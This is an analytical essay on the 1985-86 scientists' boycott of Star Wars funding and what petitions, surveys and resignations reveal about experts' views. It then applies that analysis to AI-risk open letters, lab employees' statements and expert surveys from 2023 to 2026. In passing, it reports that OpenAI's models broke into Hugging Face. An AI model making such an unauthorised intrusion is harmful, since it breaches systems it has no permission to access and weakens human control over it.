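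An application for SDI money is weak evidence that the applicant believes in missile defence. Charles describes J. R. Shealy, an electrical engineer at Cornell University, who saw SDI as a way to fund his research on growing semiconductor crystals. Ionson himself observed that people go where the money is. If a researcher would apply whether or not the shield could work, the application is no evidence that it could (a likelihood ratio of 1), and a legislator who counted 3,000 proposals as 3,000 endorsements would be mistaken. The boycott's organisers wanted to prevent that mistake, but nobody notices a scientist who quietly doesn't apply for a grant, so they needed a way for people to refuse in public.

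### What the signatories promised

David Wright, a postdoctoral researcher, and Lisbeth Gronlund, a graduate student in physics, started the campaign at Cornell in May 1985. It merged with a similar petition started by the physicists John Kogut and Michael Weissman at the University of Illinois. In the excerpt published by the American Physical Society, the signatories called SDI "ill conceived and dangerous". They argued that anyone who took part would lend their institution's name to a programme of dubious scientific validity, at a time when the SDI office wanted prestigious institutions to help it win support in Congress. They therefore promised neither to seek nor to accept SDI money, and hoped to persuade the public and Congress to oppose the programme.

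Universities tried a milder remedy than refusing the money. Cornell required its applicants for SDI funding to tell the SDI office not to use the university's name in publicity. The Cornell physicist David Mermin told Physics Today that no set of disclaimers could cancel the endorsement that every application would convey to Congress. At MIT, the physicist Vera Kistiakowsky expected the office to describe widespread participation as strong university support, whatever the participants thought. If they were right, scientists who disliked the programme could avoid endorsing it only by refusing its money.

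According to The Harvard Crimson's *A Commendable Stand* (1985), the pledge had reached more than 40 campuses by October 1985. Most of the physics faculty had signed at 12 of them, and a third of Harvard's physicists had also signed. At Illinois, 53 of the 73 physics faculty had signed by the end of September, and at Princeton, 42 of 56 faculty and senior researchers in physics had signed by early October. The organisers eventually collected about 3,850 signatures from faculty and senior researchers and 2,850 from graduate students and junior researchers. The signers included 21 Nobel laureates and nearly 60% of the combined faculties of the country's top 20 physics departments, according to Kogut's *Say No to a 'Dumb, Dangerous' Program*.

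The signing rate of nearly 60% in one particular group is more useful than the total of 6,700 names, because it also shows that just over 40% of that group did not sign. The total doesn't show how many other people saw the pledge and declined to sign it.

Some scientists wrote their own refusals. Thompson, Lawler and colleagues' *Statement on Star Wars, UC Berkeley CS Division, 1985* committed eight Berkeley computer scientists to not applying for SDI money. More than 500 British scientists made a similar promise, according to The Scientist's *U.K. Petition Rejects SDI*.

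### What a signature cost

The signatories gave up the chance of a grant, which was worth a lot to some and nothing to others, but none had to leave a job. In The Press' *Scientists vow to spurn 'star wars'* (1985), the Princeton professor Elliott Lieb said that refusing the money would probably hurt individual researchers. His colleague Peter Meyers said that the military had the money and that other research funds were getting tight.

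The SDI office said in May 1986 that it could fund only a tenth of the proposals it had received, so signers gave up only a small chance of a grant. A physicist who might otherwise have applied for $100,000 gave up about $10,000 on average, less the value of the time saved by not writing a proposal. A mathematician whose work had nothing to do with missiles gave up nothing by signing.

However, signing might endanger other grants. Donald Hicks, a senior Pentagon official, told a Senate committee in July 1985 that he was not particularly interested in funding anyone "outspoken in his rejection of department aims", even for basic research. According to Physics Today's *APS groups discuss SDI impact on physics*, the Pentagon then controlled 73% of federal research and development spending. If scientists took Hicks's threat seriously, it made their signatures better evidence that they meant what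 they signed. Students may also have worried about their careers, since many complained that they couldn't find work outside the defence sector.

Engineers, who were the most likely to receive SDI money, were less willing to sign. The petition won little support among them at Illinois. The head of electrical engineering at Cornell estimated that between a fifth and a quarter of his faculty were interested in SDI contracts, especially those who worked on microwaves, electronic devices and particle beams. Engineers who didn't sign may have wanted to keep the money, or they may have known more about the relevant technology and had a higher opinion of it. The signatures alone don't show which explanation is right.

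### How the Pentagon replied

In the Los Angeles Times article *Scientists' 'Star Wars' Protests Not Likely to Cripple Program*, Ionson said the pledge would have no impact whatsoever, because the vast majority of signatories worked in fields that were "not germane" to SDI. A colonel at the office said it had received 3,000 unsolicited proposals for basic research in the first months of 1986. Gronlund conceded that plenty of people were still willing to do SDI work, and Shealy continued his SDI research at Cornell, where the campaign had started.

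Ionson had reported nearly the same number of proposals the previous October and said each involved at least three people. That would make at least 8,100 researchers, more than ever signed the pledge. But these researchers were asking for money that the signatories were turning down, so the number of applicants is much weaker evidence of what scientists believed than the number of signatories.

The complaint about irrelevant fields had some truth. The signatories included 25 of Princeton's 42 mathematicians, and LeBlond (1986), in *Letters*, reports a similar pledge by 29 atmospheric scientists at the University of Washington. Still, scientists can judge a weapon well without doing the kind of research its developers want to fund. Atmospheric scientists know something about how air affects a laser beam on its way up, and a theoretical physicist can work out how much energy the beam must deliver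 to destroy a missile.

Much of the SDI programme's work was secret, and most university scientists had no access to it. The head of SDI, General James Abrahamson, spoke of "major breakthroughs" that few outsiders could check. The signatories judged the idea from published physics, and they had no special knowledge of how Soviet leaders would respond to it. The public could learn from their refusal what independent experts thought of the idea, but not what the programme had found in its experiments.

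### Objections from other scientists

Jack Ruina, an MIT professor, was deeply concerned about SDI's goals but opposed the boycott. In *SDI Boycott Violates Academic Freedom*, he argued that scientists rightly judge each other's work on its merits, but that academic life suffers when they press each other over which cause is just. Ionson complained that colleagues had encouraged some graduate students to withdraw their names from proposals. There was pressure in the other direction too. The University of Michigan's governing board passed a resolution encouraging scholars who wanted to do SDI research. Gordon Kane, a physicist there, had the impression that people in the engineering college who wanted to speak against the programme expected to be punished for it.

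Apart from the question of academic freedom, pressure to sign or not to sign makes both signatures and silence harder to interpret. When three-quarters of a department has signed, someone with no strong opinion may sign to avoid conflict with colleagues. An engineer who thinks the missile shield is hopeless may say nothing because his dean wants the research contracts.

Arno Penzias, who had shared a Nobel Prize in physics with Robert Wilson, wouldn't sign a statement against SDI, separate from the pledge, that Wilson had signed. He objected to scientists taking a position on research they hadn't studied, and thought that using his credentials in this way would be dishonest. His objection also applies to the pledge, because a scientist who gives up a grant shows that he is sincere but may not have studied the research any more than his neighbours have.

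Other critics thought it odd to boycott research. The Christian Science Monitor's *Against research?* treated a refusal to build a killer weapon as understandable, but not a refusal to study a defence against one. *A Disquieting Refusal* (1985), a student dissent in The Harvard Crimson, reminded Harvard's physicists that their profession had put a man on the moon.

In November 1985 Kogut told Physics Today that he didn't expect a counter-petition, because he thought the scientific case against SDI was so compelling that few physicists would defend the program in public. Two months later the magazine published *Some Physicists Speak Out in Favor of Star Wars Research* (1986). By May 1986 about 90 scientists, half of them physicists, had joined the Science and Engineering Committee for a Secure World. Its members included Harold Agnew, a former director of Los Alamos, and the physicist John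 Wheeler.

Comparing these 90 names with the 6,500 exaggerates the difference in support, because a scientist who liked the programme could apply to it and so had less reason to sign anything.

### David Parnas leaves the computing panel

In 1985 the SDI office appointed the computer scientist David Parnas to a panel on battle management, the computing needed to identify targets and assign weapons to them. The panel paid its members $1,000 a day. Parnas resigned in June and published his reasons in a set of short essays, *Software Aspects of Strategic Defense Systems* (1985).

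Parnas argued that nobody could ever have good reason to trust the software. The programmers couldn't know in advance what Soviet warheads and decoys would look like to the sensors. They couldn't test the system under realistic conditions, since that would take a nuclear attack. Large programs usually become reliable only after people use them and correct the errors they find, but a missile attack would be over too quickly for that.

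Parnas had advised the American military on software for years and did not object to defence research in general. Few people would have predicted his resignation, which made it more informative than a signature from someone who opposed every new weapon. He also gave up existing income, while most signatories gave up only potential income.

Lieutenant Colonel Simon Worden, an assistant to Abrahamson, replied to critics of the software in the Forum on Physics and Society's newsletter. He agreed that a program of ten million lines would be very hard to write, but said the critics were assuming a central computer would control every weapon. He thought the software was within the state of the art if local computers made most of the decisions. Such a design would make each program smaller, but engineers still couldn't test the software under the conditions of a nuclear war. Physics Today's *SDI*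 mentions a 1986 report in which a panel of leading programmers judged it virtually impossible to write software that would work reliably the first time it was needed.

Parnas's argument didn't depend on secret information, so other programmers could check it without trusting him. His resignation drew attention to the essays and made it harder to accuse him of promoting his own interests, but it added little evidence for anyone who understood the argument.

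### Asking physicists at random

Neither the pledge nor the counter-petition could show what physicists in general thought, since both consisted of people who had chosen to sign. The Union of Concerned Scientists, an advocacy group that opposed SDI, therefore paid a polling firm to interview 549 physicists by telephone. The firm chose them at random from the American Physical Society's directory and talked to each for about 25 minutes. Physics Today's *APS and Academy members polled on SDI; physicists mobilize* reported what they thought of each stage of the programme:

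| Stage of SDI | In favour | Opposed |
|---|---|---|
| Basic laboratory research | 77% | 21% |
| Testing | 43% | 49% |
| Deployment | 23% | 62% |

The physicists thought, by 54% to 29%, that SDI was a step in the wrong direction. According to the Los Angeles Times' *The Nation* (1986), 67% thought it very unlikely to protect the whole population, but a plurality expected that a defence could protect hardened targets such as missile silos.

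With 549 respondents, each percentage has a margin of error of about four points. The sample is therefore too small to show which view of testing was more common, but large enough to show this for research and deployment. The survey could still mislead if opponents of SDI were more willing to do a 25-minute telephone interview. The group that paid for it was not neutral, but it can't have wanted to find that 77% of physicists supported the research.

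That result also makes the pledge harder to interpret. Most physicists wanted the research to continue, but a legislator who saw more than half of the leading physics faculties refuse SDI money might have concluded that they wanted it stopped. A physicist could consistently support laboratory research while refusing the office's money to avoid endorsing Reagan's shield, but an outsider who saw only a list of names would have had trouble working this out.

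The survey also suggests that physicists objected to SDI in particular, rather than to Reagan or weapons in general. They were almost evenly divided on Reagan's overall performance, with 47% approving and 50% disapproving, and more of them supported than opposed several other weapons, including the Stealth bomber and the Trident submarine. The physicists who considered themselves best informed about SDI were also the most opposed to it. These results do not prove that the pledge's signatories were equally open-minded.

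A postal poll by William Shurcliff, a retired Harvard physicist, shows how badly self-selection can distort a poll's findings. He wrote to all 1,505 members of the National Academy of Sciences living in the United States and told them that he considered SDI "doomed to failure" and meant to use the results to persuade Congress. Just over a third replied, with 461 against the programme and 20 for it. Of those who took a side, 96% were opposed, compared with 65% in the random survey of physicists, counting only those who judged SDI a step in the right or wrong direction. Academy members may have been more sceptical, but nobody could tell from Shurcliff's poll.

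The physicists in the random survey gave up nothing by stating their opinions, and the pollster's summary kept them anonymous. Their answers were what economists call cheap talk, yet Congress learned more about the profession from the survey than from the pledge. The respondents had little reason to lie, and because they were chosen at random, their answers could represent those of other physicists. When experts are free to speak and a pollster has a list of them, a refusal may add little to a good survey except publicity.

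### The letter from the laboratories

Scientists at government and industrial laboratories were closer to SDI than most professors, but they usually couldn't choose which agency paid for their work. Physics Today observed that for some of them, taking the pledge might have meant promising to resign. In March 1986 a group led by well-known laboratory scientists circulated a letter that didn't require signers to refuse anything.

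Anderson, Backus and colleagues (1986) addressed the letter to Congress on 19 June. They complained that the administration had falsely implied that scientists were almost unanimous in supporting SDI. They did not believe anyone could make nuclear weapons obsolete in the foreseeable future, and warned that a partial defence would escalate the arms race and endanger existing treaties. They asked Congress to limit SDI to a scale suited to exploratory research, which was close to what most physicists in the survey wanted.

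More than 1,600 people had signed by then, many of them working on SDI research, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *'Star wars' under the gun*. Fisher reported in *Feedback* that the total later reached 2,100, from 81 laboratories. Ionson could hardly call the fields of sponsors such as J. Carson Mark and Edwin McMillan irrelevant. Mark had run the theoretical division at Los Alamos for 26 years, and McMillan was a former director of the Lawrence Berkeley Laboratory.

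The laboratory letter does not fit easily with a theory that credibility comes mainly from sacrifice. Its signatories kept their jobs and kept working. They may have feared annoying their managers, although it is hard to know how much. But the programme they criticised paid some of them, while an opponent on campus might have had no connection with it. Their knowledge and their apparent interest in defending the programme probably gave the letter more weight than a professor's promise to forgo an uncertain grant.

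### What the public believed

Polls show little sign that the boycott changed public opinion. In January 1985, before the boycott began, 62% of respondents to a CBS News/New York Times poll said a Star Wars system could work, and 23% said it could not. When the pollsters asked again in November, the figures were 58% and 27%.

Belief in the shield fell by four points while the pledge was spreading. If each poll questioned about 1,000 people, chance could explain a difference of that size. Even if the fall was real, the public had been hearing about SDI from many other sources, including a television and newspaper campaign by the Union of Concerned Scientists and the preparations for Reagan's November summit with Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev.

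The November poll is also an incomplete test, because the campaign still had months to run and the organisers didn't announce their 6,500 signatures until the following May. But the poll shows that most Americans still believed in the shield after scientists at more than 40 universities had begun to boycott it. A roundup in the magazine *Public Opinion* found that a slight majority thought Star Wars was a good idea, though its editors warned that answers varied greatly with the wording of the question.

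One reason for the small effect may be that people saw the dispute as political. Martin Hoffert, who spoke for the scientists supporting SDI, complained in The Christian Science Monitor's *Scientists lining up for and against Reagan's 'star wars'* that the issue had become one of "how liberal you are or how conservative you are". A voter who assumed that physicists were liberals would have expected them to boycott Reagan's programme whether or not it could work, and would have learned nothing from the boycott. The survey results on Reagan and other weapons could have corrected him, but far fewer people probably heard about those than about the boycott.

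### What Congress did with the budget

The organisers had more reason to hope for an effect on Congress, which was cutting the programme's budget requests. Physics Today's January 1987 article gives these figures, which combine the Defense and Energy Departments and are in billions of dollars:

| Fiscal year | Planned before Reagan's speech | Requested for SDI | Appropriated | Share of request cut |
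|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1985 | 1.74 | 2.00 | 1.62 | 19% |
| 1986 | 2.10 | 4.01 | 3.11 | 22% |
| 1987 | 2.55 | 5.41 | 3.53 | 35% |

The article elsewhere gives the 1987 request as $5.35 billion, which makes the cut 34%. It predicted that the gap between what the administration wanted and what Congress would pay would remain wide in 1988 and 1989.

These figures at first appear to show that the boycott worked. Congress made its deepest cut to the programme's budget request in October 1986, five months after the boycotters announced their 6,500 signatures. The budget grew by only 14% that year, after almost doubling the year before. Abrahamson had warned Congress that cutting even $1 billion from the 1987 request would have a "major, major impact" and delay the decision on whether to build the system. Congress cut nearly twice that amount. Although scientists could not slow the programme by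 refusing its money, Congress could do so by cutting the budget.

But Congress had started cutting SDI requests before the boycott. It took 19% off the request for fiscal 1985, which began in October 1984, seven months before Wright and Gronlund's campaign. The later requests were also easier to cut because they were so large. For 1987 the administration asked for 74% more than Congress had given it for 1986. Even after the cuts, SDI received 39% more in 1987 than the Pentagon had planned to spend on missile defence before Reagan's speech.

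In May 1986, 49 senators, nine of them Republicans, signed a letter objecting that the administration was pushing SDI towards a premature decision in the early 1990s, and that the programme's budget had grown faster than the technology had progressed. The scientists had been making similar arguments for a year, but so had the Office of Technology Assessment, whose findings the senators could read.

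Supporters and opponents of the boycott both thought scientific opinion mattered to legislators. On 9 May Hoffert told a Senate subcommittee that thousands of scientists and engineers agreed with his group that it was unwise to oppose SDI so early. Kogut later wrote that the scientists' campaign had convinced many members of Congress that the programme was a mistake. But he was one of the campaign's organisers, and those members might have reached the same opinion without it.

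### Other explanations for the cuts

A law passed in December 1985 limited the federal deficit for each of the next several years, so Congress had to find savings. SDI's budget request was growing by a third in a year, which made it an obvious target. In January 1987 Physics Today described SDI as limited by what was "fiscally affordable and politically possible", although its supporters had once expected only technology to limit it.

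The programme also had technical trouble. Aides to three Democratic senators interviewed more than 75 people involved in SDI and found no evidence of the breakthroughs that officials had announced. According to one count they cited, managers had cut back or reorganised almost half of the projects. SDI officials blamed the budget for such changes, while the aides blamed technical failures. Both may have contributed, since a laboratory with less money will usually drop its least promising work first.

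Some of the difficulties were obvious to non-experts. SDI officials told a Senate committee that they might need as many as 2,000 space shuttle launches to put the system into orbit. The shuttle wasn't flying at the time, and NASA hoped to reach 16 launches a year after 1988, a rate at which 2,000 launches would have taken 125 years.

The senators' aides learned about the programme by asking the people who worked on it, none of whom had to resign to tell them. This weakens the case for refusal when legislators have staff who can question insiders and understand the answers. The aides might have learned less if the insiders had been afraid to talk or if legislators hadn't thought to ask.

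Arms control gave Congress another reason to hesitate over SDI. The 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty restricted missile defences, and critics feared that testing SDI in space would break it. At a summit in Iceland in October 1986, Gorbachev offered large reductions in nuclear weapons if Reagan would confine SDI to the laboratory, and Reagan refused. Senators could oppose a rapid build-up because they wanted to keep the treaty or trade SDI for cuts in Soviet missiles, even if they thought the shield might work. In June 1986, the Christian Science Monitor named cost, arms control and feasibility as the main issues in Congress, and the boycotters could claim special expertise only in feasibility.

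Some of the programme's supporters also thought it was on the wrong course, but for nearly the opposite reasons to the boycotters. Senator Dan Quayle, Representative Jack Kemp and other conservatives told Reagan that ten years of research into a distant system was "not politically sustainable". They wanted a simpler, largely ground-based defence by the end of the decade.

Legislators had also heard scientists disagree about SDI long before the pledge. The Los Angeles Times' *Bitter Debate* describes a bitter split in the defence establishment that began with Reagan's speech. Edward Teller supported SDI, and Hans Bethe, who had led the theoretical division at Los Alamos during the Second World War, opposed it. A boycott by professors could add evidence that many scientists agreed with Bethe.

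### The American Physical Society's study

The American Physical Society commissioned a panel of experts with access to classified results to study SDI's lasers and particle beams. Jay Orear, a Cornell physicist, argued in *APS and SDI* (Physics Today, 1986) that the society should immediately warn the public that a perfect shield was a "scientific hoax". He feared that a long study would suggest the idea was plausible. In January 1986 the society's council sent his proposal to a committee.

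In 1987 the panel reported that too little was known to judge whether such weapons could work in a complete system (*Physicists Question SDI Weapons*, The Scientist). This was more cautious than the boycotters' verdict, but it still damaged officials who had been talking about breakthroughs. The panel's members had seen the secret evidence and hadn't promised to oppose the programme, so legislators could not easily call them ignorant or biased. They had studied the evidence before taking a position, as Penzias had demanded of scientists.

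The panel's study appeared after Congress had passed the 1987 budget, so it can't explain that year's cut. It could have influenced later budgets, so anyone who credits the boycott with influencing them would first have to separate the boycott's effect from the study's.

### How much the boycott could have achieved

The boycott's share of the 1987 cut was at most roughly $850 million, which is how much more SDI would have received if Congress had again removed 19% of the request, as it did before the pledge existed. This limit assumes that the deficit law, the technical failures, the treaty and the unusually large request had no additional effect, so the true figure was probably much smaller and may have been zero.

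The boycott plausibly made university participation less useful to the SDI office as publicity. After thousands of scientists had publicly refused the money, a legislator had good reason to question how much support 3,000 applications showed. Worden said the office had taken note of the physicists' "strong feelings", though he thought only a small percentage of engineers and technical people had signed. But in June 1986, a year after the campaign began, the laboratory scientists were still complaining that the administration claimed near-unanimous support.

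The boycott may have helped to produce better evidence of scientists' views than its own signatures. The Union of Concerned Scientists commissioned the random survey because people could object that petitions didn't represent the profession. The organisers of the laboratory letter had seen the SDI office dismiss campus opponents, so they recruited people it could less easily dismiss. The survey and the letter might have happened anyway, since scientists had been arguing about missile defence for years. But by 1986 the pledge had made it hard to discuss SDI without asking what physicists thought of it.

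## Statements on AI risk signed by people who kept their jobs, 2023–2026

Most people who have signed public warnings about AI since 2023 gave up nothing, and many kept building the systems they were warning about. The scientists who boycotted Star Wars, by contrast, gave up at least the chance of a grant.

### The two statements of 2023

On 22 March 2023, eight days after OpenAI released GPT-4, the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on large-scale risks from technology, published an open letter called *Pause Giant AI Experiments*. The signatories asked all AI labs to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, and asked governments to impose a moratorium if the labs didn't quickly agree. More than 30,000 people eventually signed, including the computer scientists Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, but not the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind or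 Anthropic.

Signing only required filling in a form on a website, which let pranksters add other people's names, including that of Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, who disagreed with the letter. Elon Musk signed in the same month he incorporated his own AI company, xAI. He may have been sincerely worried, but a six-month pause would also have given him time to catch up, so outsiders could learn little about the risk from his signature.

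On 30 May another nonprofit, the Center for AI Safety, published a one-sentence statement saying that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, alongside pandemics and nuclear war. This time Sam Altman, Demis Hassabis and Dario Amodei, who ran the three labs, all signed. So did Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, who had just left Google to speak freely about AI's dangers. The statement required nothing of the three companies, whereas a pause would have delayed their work by months.

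No major lab paused. In April a dozen members of the European Parliament working on the EU's AI law said they shared some of the concerns in the pause letter, and called for a world summit. About a week after the extinction statement, British Prime Minister Rishi Sunak announced one. At the summit in November, 28 countries and the European Union acknowledged that AI could cause catastrophic harm. President Joe Biden's administration obtained voluntary safety promises from seven companies in July, and in October ordered developers of the most powerful models to report their safety tests. President Donald Trump revoked that order in January 2025.

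The extinction statement may have helped bring this about. But Sunak had met Altman, Hassabis and Amodei in Downing Street six days before the statement appeared, and the White House had invited company heads to a meeting that month. Executives with that access could have made the same case in private.

In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute published a more demanding statement. Its signatories called for a ban on developing superintelligence, meaning AI that outperforms people at nearly all mental tasks, until scientists broadly agreed that it would be safe and the public supported it. The AI Safety Newsletter counted over 50,000 signatories, but governments did not impose a ban.

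### Pacing the Frontier

The statement that most lab employees signed came out on 28 July 2026, a week after OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken into Hugging Face. In *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), the signatories wrote that the leading companies believe they could be close to automating AI research. AI systems would then do much of the work of designing their successors, and might improve faster than people could learn to understand or control them. The signatories added that the world might need more time, but that each company and country was under pressure not to slow down alone. They therefore asked the American government to support an international effort to develop the "technical and governance tools" for pacing automated AI development. Such tools might include ways to check that a rival had slowed down.

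The signers wanted to be able to slow down later, with support from someone outside the companies, but they did not ask anyone to slow down yet. Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, reports that Peter Wildeford, head of policy at the AI Policy Network, had talked to many of them and said they didn't want a pause.

A GitHub user called akrolsmir (2026) saved a copy of the list on the first day, when it had 1,134 signatories, of whom 533 worked at Anthropic, 330 at OpenAI, 191 at Google and 62 at Meta. The signatories included Amodei, several of Anthropic's other founders, the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta, and Google DeepMind's chief strategy officer. They also included a recruiter, a salesperson and a content producer, so the total is higher than the number of researchers who signed.

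OpenAI and Anthropic both supported the letter as companies. In statements quoted by Gold (2026) in *Employees at the world's biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown*, OpenAI said it hoped to contribute to government-led work, and Anthropic said it was glad to see broad agreement across the field. Meta declined to comment and Google didn't immediately reply. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that Altman told reporters that OpenAI had helped shape the letter's wording and that he had already discussed the need to slow AI development with White House officials.

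The American government was already restricting individual models. In the two months before the letter, Nolan reports, Anthropic had to suspend its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models for several weeks to comply with export controls, and officials made OpenAI delay the full release of GPT-5.6. Officials had published few rules for these decisions, which were far from the international system the signatories wanted. By September, policymakers from Washington to Sacramento were rushing to impose new guardrails, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026). But Jacob Coxon had by then resigned from Anthropic and reached a much larger audience, so it is hard to say how much they were responding to the letter.

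### What a company's support does to the evidence

When a company supports a letter, its employees no longer risk their managers' goodwill by signing, and not signing may even be awkward.

Suppose again that half of a lab's researchers become alarmed if the risk is high, and 5% if it is low. If the company disapproves of a letter, 60% of the alarmed researchers and 5% of the others sign it. A particular researcher's signature raises an outsider's estimate of the chance of high risk from 10% to about 32%. If the company endorses the letter, 80% of the alarmed researchers and 40% of the others sign it, and the same signature raises the estimate only to about 14%. These invented figures show how a company's support can produce many more signatures while making each one weaker evidence.

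About three-quarters of the first day's signatures came from OpenAI and Anthropic. The 253 from Google and Meta may be better evidence of concern, because neither company had publicly backed the letter. But even employees there could see senior executives' names near the top of the list.

In akrolsmir's copy, 267 people, nearly a quarter, signed anonymously. Some of them may dislike publicity, but others presumably thought signing could still hurt them, whatever their company had said. Anonymity removes the risk that would have made their signatures more convincing.

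Coxon signed the letter about six weeks before he resigned. Robert O'Callahan and Sofia Liguori also signed it and later left Google DeepMind. In July, an outsider reading the list could not have distinguished these three from colleagues who had no intention of leaving.

It is also unclear what worried the signatories, or how worried they were. Zvi Mowshowitz writes in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* that the letter shows "unmistakably" that many lab employees expect automated AI research to accelerate soon and are terrified of what might follow. The letter is good evidence that many employees take the acceleration seriously, but much weaker evidence that they are terrified. Mowshowitz praises the wording because it let people sign without endorsing a particular view of the risks or thinking that it was time to act.

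Some signatories published comments that show how far apart they were. The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* quotes two of the more doubtful comments. Joshua Achiam of OpenAI didn't know what form the tools should take and hoped they wouldn't become excessive. Danny Sawyer of Google thought deliberate pacing would be extremely difficult and might do more harm than good, but he preferred a plan to a panicked response in a crisis. By contrast, Leo Gao of OpenAI wrote that the world was in a "deadly race" and had to coordinate to survive.

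### What a company's support adds

On the other hand, a letter signed only by dissidents could not have shown that the people who run the labs shared the worry. Tyler Johnston, founder of the AI watchdog group the Midas Project, told Nolan the agreement was striking because the companies are such bitter rivals. A legislator who thought concern about losing control of AI was a fringe view had good reason to change his mind.

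John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI who is now chief scientist at the lab Thinking Machines, signed because the letter "helps establish common knowledge" that the labs may need ways to coordinate. A fact is common knowledge when everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone else knows it, and so on. Hundreds of worried employees could each believe they were nearly alone. A public list corrects that belief and lets each employee see that the others have read it too.

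When Google and OpenAI were reportedly negotiating a military contract on terms that Anthropic had rejected, hundreds of their employees signed a letter accusing officials of trying to divide the companies. The employees wrote that this strategy "only works if none of us know where the others stand", according to TechRadar's *Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter*.

Whether common knowledge would do much to slow AI down depends on what the companies want. Axios compares their position to a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by racing whatever the other does, though both would prefer that neither raced. In that case, a company that knows its rival is worried still gains by racing. The companies would need a way to check on each other and penalise cheating, which is roughly what the signatories asked the government to help build. But perhaps each company would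 slow down if it could be sure that the others would. Then public endorsements by rivals could do a good deal to slow AI down even before any government acted.

The list shows that hundreds of people at OpenAI want the option of a slowdown, but not how many of them would stop work to get one. It therefore doesn't give the Anthropic employee who was waiting for support at other labs enough information to decide whether to quit.

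A company's endorsement may also embarrass it later. If a lobbyist for OpenAI tells Congress that slowing AI development would be absurd, someone can ask him why the company's chief scientist signed a letter asking for the means to slow it. The company could still change its position, but the risk of embarrassment is some reason to take the endorsement seriously.

### Hype, hypocrisy and the race

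Many people have dismissed warnings from AI companies as advertising. Ghaffary (2026), in *Silicon Valley voices growing concern over existential risks of AI*, describes the suspicion that tech leaders want to make their products sound powerful, present themselves as the best people to control them, or encourage regulation that benefits the biggest companies. An employee who owns shares may have some of the same motives as her chief executive. If lab employees would issue such warnings whether or not they believed them, the warnings have a likelihood ratio of 1, so outsiders should ignore them.

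This objection is strongest against the companies' own statements. It is much weaker against Bengio, a university professor who had no frontier model to sell, or against researchers who answer surveys anonymously. It also does not show that the warnings are false, since a company can profit from saying something true.

Critics who accuse the signatories of hypocrisy accept that they mean what they say, but question why they keep building something they think might kill everyone. The usual reply is that other people would build it anyway. If five labs are racing and one drops out, the danger may hardly change, and it could grow if that lab was the most careful. Someone who believes this can be terrified of AI and still work on it. According to Hindustan Times' *How Would AI Actually Kill Us All?*, OpenAI and Anthropic both set out to develop AI in a way that avoids catastrophe, and attracted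 many employees who shared that aim.

The reply makes the behaviour consistent, but all five labs can use it, and each then keeps racing because it expects the others to. The reply also holds only if a lab has no better way to influence the others. Geoffrey Irving, who has worked at both OpenAI and Google DeepMind, thinks the companies exaggerate how much of their problem is coordination. Smartmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří* reports that he told Reuters they could stop unilaterally. A company that did so would lose a great deal of money and perhaps its lead, so stopping would give governments much stronger evidence of what its leaders believe than any letter could.

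One way to test the reply is to look at what the companies do when somebody proposes rules that would bind all of them. People who race only because their rivals do should welcome strict rules for everyone, while people who want publicity or protection from competitors should prefer weak rules, or rules that burden only their competitors. If Rob Wiblin is right about the narrow bill that Anthropic had been circulating, the bill counts somewhat against the reply. But a company might also draft a weak bill because it thought a strong one couldn't pass.

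Not everyone who builds AI needs this defence. In an interview written up by Zershaaneh Qureshi, the journalist Jasmine Sun, who has spent time among Silicon Valley's AI researchers, recalls someone whose greater worry was that humans would still be in charge after superintelligence arrived, because he thought the AIs would deserve the future more. Sun doesn't think this view is common in the labs, but anyone who holds it can expect AI to replace humanity and help build it without conflict.

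### Testimony on camera

In September 2026, after Coxon's resignation, Palisade Research, a nonprofit that studies the capabilities and motivations of AI systems, published video interviews with twelve current and former employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. Irving compared humanity's chance of extinction to a coin toss. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind put it at 10% or more and called that figure ridiculously high.

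Outsiders learn more from these interviews than from a signature. Nanda had also signed *Pacing the Frontier*, as had his colleague Mary Phuong, but the list of signatories did not show his estimate of the risk. The speakers also used their own names and faces, and could not say later that they had only meant to support harmless research into governance.

Smartmania reports that Nanda stays because he believes his work directly reduces the risk. He would leave if he stopped believing this. His reason doesn't depend on what other labs do, but only people who do safety work can give it. An engineer working to make the next model more capable would need a different one. Jeffrey Ladish left Anthropic because he thought AI development needed real government oversight, and went on to lead Palisade.

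According to Punto Informatico's *Superintelligenza artificiale*, Phuong told viewers that they should certainly distrust what she said because the lab pays her. This disarming remark is not a reason to trust her more, since someone who was exaggerating could say it just as easily.

Palisade recorded 22 interviews and published 12, and it acknowledges that the twelve people in them aren't a representative sample of their colleagues. It found them through its own contacts, people with something to say were more willing to take part, and members of safety teams are overrepresented. Ladish was the only one of the twelve from Anthropic, although nearly half the first signatories of *Pacing the Frontier* worked there. The company's current staff may have been reluctant to appear, or Palisade may not have known many of them.

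### Asking the whole field

Signatures and interviews come only from people who choose to give them, while a survey can reach people who would never sign a letter, as the 1986 telephone poll of physicists did. The research group AI Impacts runs the best-known series of surveys on AI, contacting researchers who have published at leading conferences and in leading journals. Its *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023) had 2,778 participants, about 15% of those invited. When asked for the probability that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of power, half of those who answered put it at 5% or more, and the mean was 16.2%.

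AI Impacts repeated the survey in December 2024, but the results came out only in September 2026. Smartmania reports a median of 10% and a mean of 18% from the 1,489 people who answered a question about extinction or severe disempowerment. The mean hardly changed from the previous survey, so the rise in the median from 5% to 10% is weak evidence that researchers had become twice as worried. People also tend to answer such questions in round numbers, so a small shift in opinion can move the median that far. The survey took place before the Hugging Face break-in and the other events that alarmed lab employees in 2026, so the answers don't reflect them.

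Only about a tenth of the researchers contacted in 2024 replied to the survey. If half of those who replied put the risk at 10% or higher, the share of all invited researchers who hold that view could be anywhere from 5%, if nobody else agreed, to 95%, if everyone else did. The true share is very unlikely to be near either extreme, but the 1,489 answers can't narrow the range unless the people who replied resemble those who didn't. Researchers who worry about extinction might be keener to take part, or they might be too busy working on the problem.

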